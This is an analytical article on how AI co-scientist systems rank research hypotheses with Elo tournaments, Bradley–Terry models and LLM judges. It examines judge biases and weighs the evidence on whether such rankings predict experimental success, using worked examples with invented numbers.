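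The standard measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions. For a hypothesis that is either true or false, with probability $p$ before the test and $q$ after it, the surprise in bits is:

$$q\log_2\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

This is zero if the estimate doesn't change, and especially large when the model was confident and the result reverses its estimate. AutoDiscovery's own calculation may be more elaborate, but this simple version shows which results such a search would rank highly. The following results from hospital records are invented.

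| Result | Belief before | Belief after | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older patients stay longer | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| A disputed treatment shortens stays | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Patients admitted at weekends stay longer | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Babies have more heart attacks than any other group | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.54 |

The first result deserves its low score because it is obvious. The last has by far the highest score but is probably a mistake. Perhaps the hospital enters an age of 0 when it doesn't know a patient's age. A person who worked with the records would recognise the problem at once, but a model that accepted the result would treat it as the best discovery in the dataset. As with Kosmos, the scientist sees the findings only after the run, so the system could spend much of its time following up the error.

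The disputed treatment shows the opposite problem. Doctors may have argued about it for years, and strong evidence could change how they treat patients. But the LLM had already rated the treatment as probably effective, so the result scores half as much as the weekend finding. AutoDiscovery uses the LLM's surprise in place of the scientist's interest. The two often overlap, because a result that contradicts widely held beliefs tends to interest people too. They differ when the LLM lacks the specialist's knowledge, when it assigns high confidence to a false claim, or when a result is important but not unexpected. Switching to another LLM could also change which findings rank highest, even with the same data.

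### Choosing between the forms

| Form of the goal | What the person fixes | What the system decides |
|---|---|---|
| Code template | The starting method, the data and the first measures | Which changes to try and how to interpret the results |
| Topic description | The subject area and some suggested datasets | The hypothesis, the code, the final choice of data and the measures |
| Dataset and open question | The data and the objective | Which hypotheses to test and which findings to pursue |
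| Scoring program | The exact measure and any settings that must not change | The method, and any trade-off that the score omits |
| Dataset alone | The data | The questions, according to what surprises the model |

A scoring program lets a scientist specify exactly what to measure, but gives no control over anything it leaves out. This works well for a problem like matrix multiplication, where nearly all anyone wants is a correct answer in fewer steps. It works less well for the robot, and hardly at all for the manager with the hospital records, who may not know what a useful answer looks like until one appears. Asking an open question avoids committing to the wrong measure too early, but the system then chooses the direction, and the manager doesn't learn what it chose until the report arrives.

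Scientists can combine these forms. Zhang and colleagues used a written description, a score and a list of fixed settings together, and a scientist with an open question could add a few sentences about which answers they could act on. But most scientific tasks have no program that can reliably check an answer, as Queen and colleagues point out. No quick calculation can show whether a hypothesis about the cause of ALS is right, for example, so the system has to compare such hypotheses by some form of judgement.

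## How hypotheses are ranked

When no program can check a hypothesis, co-scientist systems usually rely on an LLM judge in place of a human reviewer. The judge can score each hypothesis separately, or compare two and pick the better one. Co-Scientist mainly compares hypotheses in pairs and uses Elo ratings to turn the results into a single ranked list.

### Elo ratings

The physicist Arpad Elo designed these ratings for chess. The gap between two players' ratings gives a prediction for their next game. If hypotheses A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, then A's expected score is:

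$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If there are no draws, this is the probability that A wins. It is 0.5 when the ratings are equal, about 0.76 when A is 200 points ahead, and about 0.91 when A is 400 points ahead. After the match, A's new rating is:

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

Here $S_A$ is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and $K$ determines how far one result can move a rating. Gottweis and colleagues don't give their value of $K$, so the examples below assume 32, a common choice in chess.

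Suppose a match pairs two new hypotheses, each rated 1200. The winner gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points and moves to 1216, while the loser drops to 1184. A hypothesis at 1200 that beats one at 1400 gains more, about 24 points, because its expected score was only 0.24. If the higher-rated hypothesis had won that match, it would have gained about 8 points.

The winner gains as many points as the loser loses, so if every hypothesis starts at 1200, the average stays at 1200 however good or bad the hypotheses are. A rating of 1400 means that a hypothesis has done well against others in the same run. It cannot be compared with a 1400 from a different run, and the best hypothesis in a poor batch can have a high rating.

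The formula also does not include the margin of victory, so a hypothesis that barely wins gets as many points as one that wins easily. Gottweis and colleagues leave open the possibility of extending the method and cite a version of Elo that includes margins.

### Co-Scientist's tournament

A hypothesis enters the tournament after the Reflection agent has reviewed it. The Ranking agent gives it a rating of 1200 and starts matching it against other hypotheses.

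A set of 100 hypotheses has 4,950 possible pairs, and comparing them all would take a lot of computing time. The Ranking agent therefore prioritizes new and high-ranked hypotheses. This makes sense because a new hypothesis's rating doesn't yet reflect its quality, and the order near the top determines the shortlist.

The agent also tends to match similar hypotheses, which Gottweis and colleagues describe as similar in content in their main description but similar in Elo rating in their pseudocode. Either could be useful, because matches between hypotheses with similar ratings are the hardest to predict and so add the most information, while matches between similar ideas help determine which version of an idea is best. The two rules may often select the same pairs, because similar ideas tended to have similar quality scores in Google's tests.

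The Proximity agent measures how similar each pair of hypotheses is, for instance by comparing their text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text), and records the results in a graph that connects related hypotheses. The system uses this graph to show the scientist a varied set of hypotheses, which a list of the highest rated might not provide.

Matching only similar ideas can distort the ratings. Suppose half the hypotheses about ALS involve nuclear pores, half involve lipids, and no idea from one group is ever matched against an idea from the other. Each group's average rating stays at 1200, even if every nuclear-pore idea is better than every lipid idea, so the best lipid idea could end with the same rating as the best nuclear-pore idea. Co-Scientist makes matches within a group more likely but still allows matches between groups. It also adds matches between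 high-ranked hypotheses, which should compare the best ideas from each group, so the distortion is probably minor unless the run is short.

The system compares high-ranked hypotheses in simulated debates that last several turns, and lower-ranked ones in a single turn, which takes less compute. It therefore judges hypotheses most carefully where their order matters most, but a good idea that loses a few quick comparisons early may never be debated.

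The Supervisor orders more matches whenever its task queue is empty. In the pseudocode, the main loop ends once the run reaches a maximum number of hypotheses or a maximum number of matches per hypothesis. Gottweis and colleagues don't give either limit. The Meta-review agent writes its overview for the scientist from the ten highest-ranked hypotheses.

### The ranking prompts and a sample match

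Gottweis and colleagues published both ranking prompts. Each contains the goal, the preferences, the two hypotheses and a review of each hypothesis. In a single-turn comparison, the LLM gives brief reasons and picks a winner. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore any numerical scores in the reviews, since scores from different reviews may not be comparable.

In a debate, one LLM plays a whole panel of experts, who have no prior preference for either hypothesis. The panel summarises the hypotheses and their reviews, then asks questions and looks for weaknesses. It usually takes three to five turns to reach a decision, with a maximum of ten. (The pseudocode describes a slightly different debate, between two scientists who each defend one hypothesis.)

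The debate prompt also lists criteria for the panel to consider: whether each hypothesis is detailed enough, likely to be correct, and desirable to implement, and how useful, practical, and novel it is. The list is fixed in the template, so it applies whatever the scientist asked for. A microbiologist who wants to explain an oddity in bacteria may not care about practical uses, but the panel will consider them anyway unless the stated preferences outweigh the list.

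The sample match was between the nuclear-pore hypothesis and the idea about stress responses and lipids. The first expert asked whether TDP-43 getting trapped at the pore was really different from its well-known tendency to build up in the wrong place. The second wanted evidence that the stress response, which most researchers see as a reaction to damage, could trigger the disease. The third gave the lipid idea a little support by mentioning some reports that long-lasting, low-level stress responses can be harmful.

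The published excerpt does not include a full answer to these objections for either hypothesis. The third expert nevertheless chose the nuclear-pore idea as the "more grounded approach", partly because laboratories could test it with standard experiments and commercially available antibodies. The expert described the other idea as high-risk and high-reward, and was cautious because only one could be chosen.

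The prompt requires the panel to assume that only one hypothesis can go ahead. A scientist with the money to test five might want four safe ideas and one risky one. The tournament cannot account for this, because the judge compares two hypotheses at a time and never considers the shortlist as a whole.

### Revised hypotheses and recurring criticisms

When the hypotheses stop improving, the Supervisor assigns the top five to the Evolution agent. The agent can merge or simplify them, read more articles to fill gaps in the reasoning, repair weak assumptions, or use them as analogies for quite different hypotheses.

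Each revision goes through review and enters the tournament at 1200, even if the original has a much higher rating. With $K$ = 32, a revision would need ten straight wins against opponents rated 1400 to pass 1400. Starting at 1200 keeps a flawed revision from taking the original's place. But a good revision that arrives late may run out of matches before it reaches the shortlist, which is another reason to give new hypotheses priority.

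The leukaemia proposal for KIRA6 ends with a note that it was revised in response to feedback and now covers more cell lines and more ways in which leukaemia resists treatment. The published review then includes requests for more cell lines and more work on resistance. The new version may still have had too little of both, but a reviewer could make the same requests about almost any cancer drug. Such criticism can lead to more revisions without making the idea much better.

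The Meta-review agent's summary of recurring criticisms is added to later prompts, so it also informs new ideas and revisions. In the ALS example, one of these criticisms is that many hypotheses don't explain why the disease mainly affects motor neurons, the nerve cells that control muscles. The same criticism appears in the sample review of the nuclear-pore hypothesis, and the panel in the sample match wanted experiments to address it. A later hypothesis that addresses it from the start should do better in the tournament and should also be a better hypothesis, because any theory of ALS needs to explain why motor neurons are the main cells affected.

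Other parts of the summary are more a matter of preference, such as the advice to favour whatever researchers can test in a reasonable time and on a reasonable budget when an idea could be either too simple or too complex. Researchers with ample time and money might disagree. According to Gottweis and colleagues, the Generation agent uses the feedback selectively to avoid fitting new ideas too closely to past criticisms.

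### Order of presentation

An LLM judge may favour a hypothesis because of its position in the prompt. Gottweis and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash, given a simple comparison prompt, tended to favour whichever hypothesis came second.

Elo ratings can turn a small bias from presentation order into a noticeable gap. Suppose two hypotheses are equally good, but the judge picks the one presented second 60% of the time. If the same hypothesis were always presented second, its rating would tend to settle about 70 points above the other's, because the Elo formula predicts a 60% chance of winning at that gap. If the order is random, the bias mostly adds noise.

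A more thorough remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count a draw if the results disagree, though this doubles the number of judgements. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoScientist*, swapped the order in this way when they used an LLM to compare their automated scientist system with others.

Gottweis and colleagues report that their debate prompt almost eliminated the bias. But the tournament uses debates only for high-ranked hypotheses, so the bias could still affect which hypotheses rank high enough to be debated. The published description omits how the system decides which hypothesis to put first.

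### Circular preferences

Elo ratings place every hypothesis on a single scale. This works only if the judge's choices roughly fit such a scale, and they may not if the judge weighs several criteria. In this invented example, 3 is the best score on each criterion and 1 is the worst.

| Hypothesis | Novelty | Plausibility | Testability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

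Suppose the judge picks whichever hypothesis is better on most criteria. A beats B on novelty and plausibility. B beats C on novelty and testability. But C beats A on plausibility and testability, so no hypothesis beats both of the others. If all three start with a rating of 1200 and are compared in that order, their ratings change as follows.

| Match | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1200 | 1200 | 1200 |
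| A beats B | 1216 | 1184 | 1200 |
| B beats C | 1216 | 1200.7 | 1183.3 |
| C beats A | 1198.5 | 1200.7 | 1200.8 |

C finishes first and A last only because of the order of the matches. If B had played C first, then C had played A, and then A had played B, with the same winner in each match, A would have finished first with 1200.8 and B last.

These gaps are tiny, and a scientist would treat the three as equal. Missing matches are a bigger problem. If A and C never meet, A finishes almost 33 points above C, although the judge would have chosen C. Co-Scientist runs only some of the possible matches, so a ranking can depend on which ones it runs. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Elo has limitations, citing a study of this problem, but still consider the ratings a good guide to relative rank.

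### Too few matches

A short run of luck can also give equally good hypotheses different ratings. An average hypothesis has a one-in-eight chance of winning its first three matches against other average hypotheses. If its opponents are all rated 1200, three wins raise its rating to about 1246, while three losses would lower it to about 1154. The formula would then give the lucky hypothesis a 63% chance of beating the unlucky one, although the true chance is 50%.

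If a run produced 40 average hypotheses and each played only three matches, about five would win all three by luck, and some of those could easily end up on the shortlist. More matches would fix this, since the lucky hypotheses would start to lose. Reducing $K$ would make each lucky win count for less, but good new hypotheses would also rise more slowly.

### One judge's preferences

Playing more matches doesn't correct a consistent bias in the judge. If a judge preferred cautious ideas to equally good bold ones 60% of the time, the cautious ideas would gain the same 70-point lead as in the example about order. Swapping the order of the ideas wouldn't remove this lead, and more matches would only make it appear more reliably.

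In Co-Scientist, such a preference can affect more than the final list. The Evolution agent works from the top five hypotheses, so if those are all cautious, most of the revisions probably will be too. The Meta-review agent then draws on debates in which cautious ideas won, and its summary influences new hypotheses and reviews. In Gottweis and colleagues' study, every agent ran on Gemini 2.0 models, so the judge probably shared some blind spots with the agents that wrote and reviewed the hypotheses.

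*Model Discovery Agent* describes the whole process as a search for hypotheses that an internal LLM judge rates highly, without an explicit estimate of how probable each mechanism is. Gottweis and colleagues stress that the system does not directly optimise for Elo ratings. The individual agents do not, but choosing the highest-rated hypotheses for further development still gives the judge's preferences a large influence on the search.

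Scientists can partly counter this by stating their preferences in the goal or by adding their own reviews and ideas during the run.

### Robin's comparisons

Robin, FutureHouse's system for proposing treatments, runs two rounds of ranking with an LLM judge (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, *Robin*, 2025). It starts from the name of a disease, identifies ten possible mechanisms, and writes a report on a laboratory test for each. The judge compares the reports in pairs. Robin then uses the winning report to propose 30 candidate drugs, which the judge also compares, considering each drug's scientific rationale, its pharmacological profile and the quality of the supporting research.

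The ranking of tests therefore matters more than the ranking of drugs. A scientist can choose the eighth drug on the list, but all 30 candidates depend on the one test that ranked first. In the published project on dry age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, that test measured how well cells behind the retina engulf and clear waste, so a drug that might have helped in some other way was unlikely to appear on the list.

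If there are 25 or fewer items, Robin's judge compares every pair, which takes at most 300 comparisons. For longer lists, Robin chooses 300 pairs at random. With 30 drugs, that is about two-thirds of the 435 possible pairs, and each drug appears in 20 comparisons on average. With 100 drugs, each would appear in only six, so the same limit would give a much noisier ranking.

Robin does not update ratings after each match. It collects all the results and fits a Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which gives each item a positive strength $p$ and assumes that:

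$$P(A\text{ beats }B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

If A beats B in three of four matches and neither plays anyone else, the best fit makes A three times as strong as B. The formula is the same as Elo's expected score if $p = 10^{R/400}$, where $p$ is strength and $R$ is Elo rating, so a three-to-one strength ratio corresponds to a gap of about 191 Elo points.

The order of the matches can affect Elo ratings but not Robin's model. In the circular example, the model would give A, B and C equal strengths, which describes the results better. Robin can wait for all the results because its list is fixed before the comparisons start. Co-Scientist adds hypotheses during the tournament, so it needs ratings it can use straight away. It could still fit a model like Robin's to all the results at the end, which would remove the effect of match order from the shortlist.

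To set the criteria for Robin's judge, Ghareeb and colleagues asked experts to compare pairs of Robin's drug candidates, then gave the results to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the judge's prompt. This unusual method could help scientists who recognise a good candidate at once but struggle to write a list of criteria. But anyone who reuses the prompt will be applying those experts' preferences.

When shown the same pair again, the judge made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the experts were not very consistent, possibly because many of the pairs were close. The judge's consistency makes the ranking easier to reproduce, but it doesn't show that the judge picks the better proposal, since a judge that always preferred the longer one would also be consistent.

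Robin used OpenAI's o4-mini to propose hypotheses and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to compare them. Using different models may reduce the risk that the judging model favours ideas written in its own style, although models from different companies can still share many preferences.

### EvoScientist's tournament

EvoScientist, an automated system for research on AI, chooses among up to 21 ideas using an Elo tournament that compares them on novelty, feasibility, relevance and clarity. It expands the winning idea into a full research proposal, then writes and runs the code to test it.

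Ranking the best idea first matters much more in EvoScientist than in Co-Scientist. If EvoScientist ranks the best idea third, it won't test that idea in that project, whereas a scientist using Co-Scientist will probably still read the third-ranked hypothesis.

EvoScientist summarises the research directions behind the top three ideas, stores the summary in a memory, and retrieves the most relevant entries for later projects. A judge's preferences can therefore influence later projects, even when their users have different goals. The system also records directions that failed in experiments, which gives it some protection against ideas that the judge ranks highly but that don't work.

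Clarity is a questionable criterion for choosing what to investigate. A clear idea is easier to test, but clarity partly depends on how well the idea is written up, and a system can rewrite a vague description of a good idea. Lyu and colleagues think their tournament tends to favour more explicit ideas. Co-Scientist has a milder version of this problem, since its debate panel considers whether each hypothesis has enough detail.

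### Scores from an automated reviewer

The AI Scientist scores ideas and papers individually. It rates its ideas for interestingness, feasibility and novelty before testing them. Once a paper is finished, its automated reviewer fills in a form like those used by machine-learning conferences, which includes an overall score.

*EvoSci* (Xiong, Ren and Xiong, 2026) adapted this approach to compare research ideas from its own system and four others. Several LLM reviewers scored each idea separately, using forms modelled on those of two major conferences, and another LLM combined their reviews. The researchers also ran a five-round tournament in which every idea started with one point and gained another for each win.

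The paper calls the tournament's results Elo-based, but the procedure it describes only counts wins, so beating the best idea earns no more points than beating the worst. An idea's total can only be a whole number from one to six. If all 50 ideas on a topic (ten from each system) competed together, at least nine would share the same total.

The judge's question was also very different from Co-Scientist's. A top AI conference had supposedly accepted one of the two ideas and rejected the other, and the judge had to pick the accepted one. This may be a reasonable way to compare whole systems, but using it to choose hypotheses for a particular scientist would replace the scientist's preferences with the LLM's estimate of what conference reviewers like.

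### Why designers prefer comparisons

Scoring hypotheses individually takes only one judgement each, but many hypotheses get the same score. In Google's drug-repurposing study, for example, well over a thousand drug-cancer pairs received high scores, so the scores were little help in choosing five to test.

A judge that gives scores also has to apply the same standard every time. If the standard is slightly looser in one review than in another, the better hypothesis can get the lower score. In a comparison, the same judge assesses both hypotheses at once, so its overall strictness doesn't affect which one wins. This is why Co-Scientist's judge must ignore the scores in the reviews. Lyu and colleagues give a similar reason for using a tournament in EvoScientist, saying that it can produce a stable ranking from noisy judgements without calibrated scores. Xiong and colleagues add that, in earlier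 studies, LLMs agreed more with human experts when comparing ideas than when scoring them.

Comparing hypotheses can't show whether any of them is good enough to test, because one will come first even if all of them are bad. Co-Scientist deals with this by using the Reflection agent's reviews to remove hypotheses with obvious flaws and a tournament to rank the rest. A scientist deciding whether the top hypothesis is worth the cost of an experiment can also learn more from its reviews than from its rating.

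## Whether the rankings track scientific merit

A hypothesis can rank highly because an LLM judge rates it well, because experts would rate it well, or because it would hold up in an experiment. A scientist paying for the experiment mostly wants to know whether the hypothesis will hold up, but much of the published evidence is about ratings from judges and experts, which are far cheaper to collect.

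### What the judge prefers

Co-Scientist's largest test covers 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine, with some in mathematics and physics. Gottweis and colleagues split each run into ten equal periods. For each, they recorded the highest Elo rating among the new hypotheses and the average rating of the top ten. Averaged over all the goals, both figures rose as the runs went on.

The ratings come from the system's own tournament, so the rise means that the Ranking agent preferred later hypotheses to earlier ones. That result was not guaranteed, since a late hypothesis starts at 1200 with less time to climb, and the agents could easily have kept producing hypotheses that ranked no higher. But the agents write many of the later hypotheses by revising earlier winners, and their prompts include a summary of the reviewers' recurring complaints. Ratings would rise if the science was improving,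 or if the agents were only getting better at writing hypotheses that the Ranking agent prefers.

For 15 of the goals, the researchers also entered answers from five plain LLMs and the "best guess" of the specialist who had written the goal into the tournament. With enough computing time, Co-Scientist overtook them all, although two of the plain models, o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1, were competitive and used much less computation. In a chart caption, Gottweis and colleagues describe the winning hypotheses as higher in quality than those of human experts. This claim is too strong because they measured quality by Co-Scientist's own Elo rating, which they note elsewhere is not independent ground truth. A specialist's best guess is probably also shorter than a hypothesis that agents have expanded over several rounds, and the debate prompt tells the judge to consider whether each idea has enough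 detail.

Gottweis and colleagues then had four other judges, two OpenAI models and two Gemini models, rank the outputs of Co-Scientist and three plain LLMs on the same 15 goals. All four ranked Co-Scientist first on average. The OpenAI results make it unlikely that Co-Scientist won only because Gemini models rate Gemini's style more highly.

However, different LLMs can share preferences. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave models a research goal and the results so far, then compared the next step each model chose with the one the human authors had proposed. Some of the differences were stable, and different models tended to differ from the human authors in the same way, often preferring to scale up or generalise the existing result. Trehan and Chopra don't assume that the human authors' choices were correct. But if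 several LLMs share a preference, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent reviewers.

### What experts prefer

The specialists' blind comparison of Co-Scientist with three plain LLMs covered 11 of the 15 goals. Co-Scientist's average rank of 2.36 was only slightly better than the 2.5 expected by chance, but it had the highest ratings for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09 out of 5).

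Co-Scientist's ranks over the 11 goals add up to 26, while random ranking would give 27.5 on average. If the specialists had ranked it one position lower on two goals, it would have done worse than the random average. Gottweis and colleagues consider the specialists' preferences to be in line with the Elo ratings. Both do favor Co-Scientist, but it won clearly on Elo, while the specialists barely distinguished between the systems.

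This test also compares whole systems, so it doesn't show whether the first hypothesis is better than the twentieth from the same run, which a scientist with a shortlist needs to know.

A larger expert study also doesn't compare the ratings of proposals that Co-Scientist ranked high and low. Nine oncologists and haematologists, in two groups, rated 78 of Co-Scientist's drug-repurposing proposals on 15 questions about their importance and approach. Both groups gave mostly favourable ratings and agreed well with each other, with a rank correlation of 0.745 (1 would be perfect agreement). But an oncologist had already removed the implausible proposals, which Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge may explain part of the result.

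*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested LLM judges on individual pairs of ideas, in AI safety rather than biology. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals for 45 prompts, each describing a research problem. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time.

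The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the answers. Each model's margin of error is about ten points either way, so Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance. The other models agreed with as few as about 41%, and none did clearly better than chance.

Several details of the TASTE results matter for a tournament:

- **Order:** Swapping two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models that were more sensitive to order also tended to be less accurate.
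- **Effort:** Fable 5 improved from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort. This gives some support to Co-Scientist's practice of spending more computation on the matches that matter most. But no other model improved consistently with more effort.
- **Shared prompts:** Fable 5 agreed with 69% of the answers on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. If that figure comes from the same setup as the overall 60%, it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right.

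Those 18 pairs most resemble Co-Scientist's matches, in which both hypotheses always answer the same goal. Baig and colleagues found that the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, which they had asked the human raters not to focus on. When they hid the prompt, accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Co-Scientist users do want hypotheses that answer the goal, so this bias may do less harm in that system. It could still lead a hypothesis that answers the goal neatly to beat a scientifically better one, but 18 pairs are too few to estimate how often.

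A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. This seems fair for the researchers, who had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals before the discussions, or six minutes each. But real users may not have much longer. In the leukaemia study, oncologists received the 30 top-ranked drugs. If this was the list they reviewed in the roughly three hours Gottweis and colleagues report, they also spent about six minutes on each drug.

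Experts' preferences are an unreliable standard when two ideas are close. The experts who compared Robin's drug candidates repeated their choices only 61% of the time, so a judge that disagrees with an expert on a close pair may not be wrong.

*OmniScientist* (2025) introduced ScienceArena, a website that ranks research outputs by experts' preferences. Experts compare anonymous outputs in pairs, and their votes determine the Elo ratings. Voting works for comparing a few systems over many months, but a laboratory could not find enough experts to vote on hundreds of new hypotheses in every run.

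### What proves correct

Gottweis and colleagues also checked Elo ratings against questions with known answers. They took an especially hard subset of GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry, and entered each question as a research goal. They grouped Co-Scientist's responses into bands of 50 Elo points. Responses in higher bands were correct more often, and the top-rated response was correct for 78.4% of the questions.

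The rating bands need careful interpretation because ratings from different runs are not comparable and each band mixes responses to easy and hard questions. To allow for this, the researchers had plain Gemini 2.0 models answer each question 32 times and charted how well they did on the questions in each band. They also ranked the responses to each question separately, which avoids the problem. Higher-ranked responses were still more accurate on average, so the ranking contains some information about which answers are right.

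The 78.4% accuracy on GPQA doesn't show how much the tournament added, because Gottweis and colleagues don't report how often a response picked at random from the same runs would have been correct. GPQA questions also have settled answers, and chemistry that a model learned in training may help it recognise them. That knowledge might be little help in choosing between two new ideas about ALS.

A second benchmark is closer to real research. The researchers chose 200 papers from bioRxiv, a site where biologists post papers before peer review. All were newer than the model's training data. Co-Scientist had to rediscover a hypothesis from each paper, and the researchers filtered its search results to hide the answer.

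They used this benchmark and GPQA to test whether the reviews could separate correct hypotheses from incorrect ones. They measured this with AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct hypothesis has a higher review score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Type of review | AUC on GPQA (1,680 ideas) | AUC on rediscovery (600 ideas) |
|---|---|---|
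| Full review | 0.629 | 0.521 |
| Full review with guidance from the Meta-review agent | 0.634 | 0.597 |

Gottweis and colleagues present the rise from 0.521 to 0.597 as evidence that the Meta-review agent helps, and it probably does. But without its guidance, the reviews were statistically indistinguishable from guessing on open research problems. Guessing would score 0.5, and the standard error on 0.521 would be about 0.024 even if half of the 600 ideas were correct, which would make the estimate about as precise as possible. With the guidance, a correct hypothesis had a better score than an incorrect one about six times in ten.

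There are reasons to think the tournament does better than this. The guided reviews cover promising, top-ranked ideas, which are harder to tell apart than randomly chosen ones. The benchmark may also count a true hypothesis as wrong if it differs from the one in the paper. And the tournament judge compares ideas directly and must ignore the review scores.

Gottweis and colleagues tested such comparisons in matches where one of the two ideas was correct. In 2,000 ordinary matches, the debate prompt was no more accurate than the simple prompt with Gemini 2.0 Flash, but it was more accurate with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 1,800 matches between highly rated ideas, the debate prompt was more accurate with both models. This supports the decision to reserve debates for top-ranked ideas.

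Literature search made the Reflection agent much better at recognising that published ideas were not new. It also raised the agent's average correctness score for the same ideas, all of which counted as correct, from 7.4 to 8.46 out of 10. But the agent was free to find the papers that the ideas came from. A novelty check should do this, but it makes the higher scores weak evidence of how well the agent judges the correctness of a new idea, which has no such paper to find. On GPQA, search raised the AUC only from 0.643 to 0.651.

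Still, a system that checks novelty against the literature does more than many others. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems, mostly in computing, and found that only 38% reported any method for verifying novelty.

### Ideas before and after people carried them out

Chenglei Si and colleagues ran two studies that connect opinions about ideas with results. In the first, which involved more than 100 natural language processing researchers, the researchers judged LLM ideas more novel than experts' ideas. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) notes that the study also found problems with the variety of the LLM's ideas and its ability to evaluate them.

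The ideas had already been selected by a process similar to Co-Scientist's. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a Swiss tournament, which compares each idea with others that have a similar win-loss record.

For the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues recruited 43 experts to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from the LLM and some from people. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. These are the average changes in score, on a 10-point scale, from the review of the idea to that of the finished project.

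| Measure | LLM ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Scores for the LLM ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas on all four measures. Before the projects began, reviewers gave the LLM ideas an average score of 6.00 for expected effectiveness, against 4.83 for the human ideas. Afterwards, the LLM ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78. That final difference was not statistically significant, so the study shows that the LLM ideas lost their lead, but not that they were worse. Si and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the larger drop came from changes people made to the ideas while carrying out the projects.

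The human experts who reviewed the LLM ideas overrated them, so an LLM judge that matched expert opinion perfectly would have made the same mistake. Good results on a test like TASTE would therefore not be enough to show that a ranking predicts success.

The LLM in those studies is also well behind current ones, and some newer tests are more encouraging. *TasteVal* (2026) scores models' choices of experiments by results rather than preferences, and the best model beat the expert baseline. This is compatible with the poor scores on TASTE, because a model can disagree with experts and still choose experiments that work.

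Choosing a good question may be harder for AI than designing a good study. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared new models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Co-Scientist's task falls between these two tasks, since a scientist supplies the question and the system chooses among possible answers.

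### The persuasion objection

A critic could say that a tournament selects whatever persuades the judge, which works only from text and cannot observe cells. After enough rounds of revision, the top-ranked hypotheses may be those hardest for this judge to fault, whether or not they are more likely to be true.

Gottweis and colleagues' test of the Evolution agent gives this objection some support. On GPQA, the judge ranked a revised answer first on 134 of 150 questions. Of those 134 questions, the best revised answer was correct on 101 (75.4%) and the best original on 95 (70.9%). The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −2 to 11 percentage points, so the revisions may not have improved accuracy at all, even though the judge usually ranked one first.

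This doesn't prove that better writing swayed the judge. On many questions both answers must have been correct, so preferring the revised one did no harm. There may also have been more revised answers than originals. On the rediscovery benchmark, revision raised the average quality score from 4.7 to 5.6 out of 10. The interval for the gain was 0.05 to 1.7, so the gain is probably real but could be very small.

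LLM proposals also seem to be stronger in presentation than in their chances of success. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from LLM agents with research papers published in 2026. In a blinded review, experts rated the LLM proposals below the papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success. Proposals whose ideas no human paper shared did worst, which suggests that they were mostly weak ideas rather than good ones people had overlooked. A judge that gives much weight to presentation is therefore likely to overrate LLM proposals.

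Ding and colleagues make the objection more broadly, arguing that a discovery is trustworthy when it is judged by an outside verifier, such as a proof checker or a physical experiment, rather than by the model itself. They cite ChemCrow, a chemistry agent whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work. GPT-4 is now very old, but the same worry applies whenever a model judges its own output.

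A defender of the tournament can reply that it only has to save experts' time. Scientists still read the shortlist and test hypotheses in the laboratory rather than accepting a high rating as proof, so even a weak ranking is useful if it shows them more good ideas than a random selection would.

An example with invented numbers shows to what extent this reply is correct. Suppose a run produces 300 hypotheses, 30 of which would succeed in the laboratory, and the scientist has time to read 30. The table assumes that the judge's scores for good and bad hypotheses follow bell curves of the same width.

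| AUC of the ranking | Good hypotheses among the 30 the scientist reads |
|---|---|
| 0.50 (chance) | 3 |
| 0.52 | 3.3 |
| 0.60 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 9.5 |
| 0.90 | 17 |

Even an AUC of 0.60 gives the scientist five good hypotheses instead of three for the same reading time. That would be well worth having, since a run costs far less than the experiments. But the scientist would still miss 25 of the 30 good hypotheses, and at an AUC of 0.52 the benefit almost disappears.

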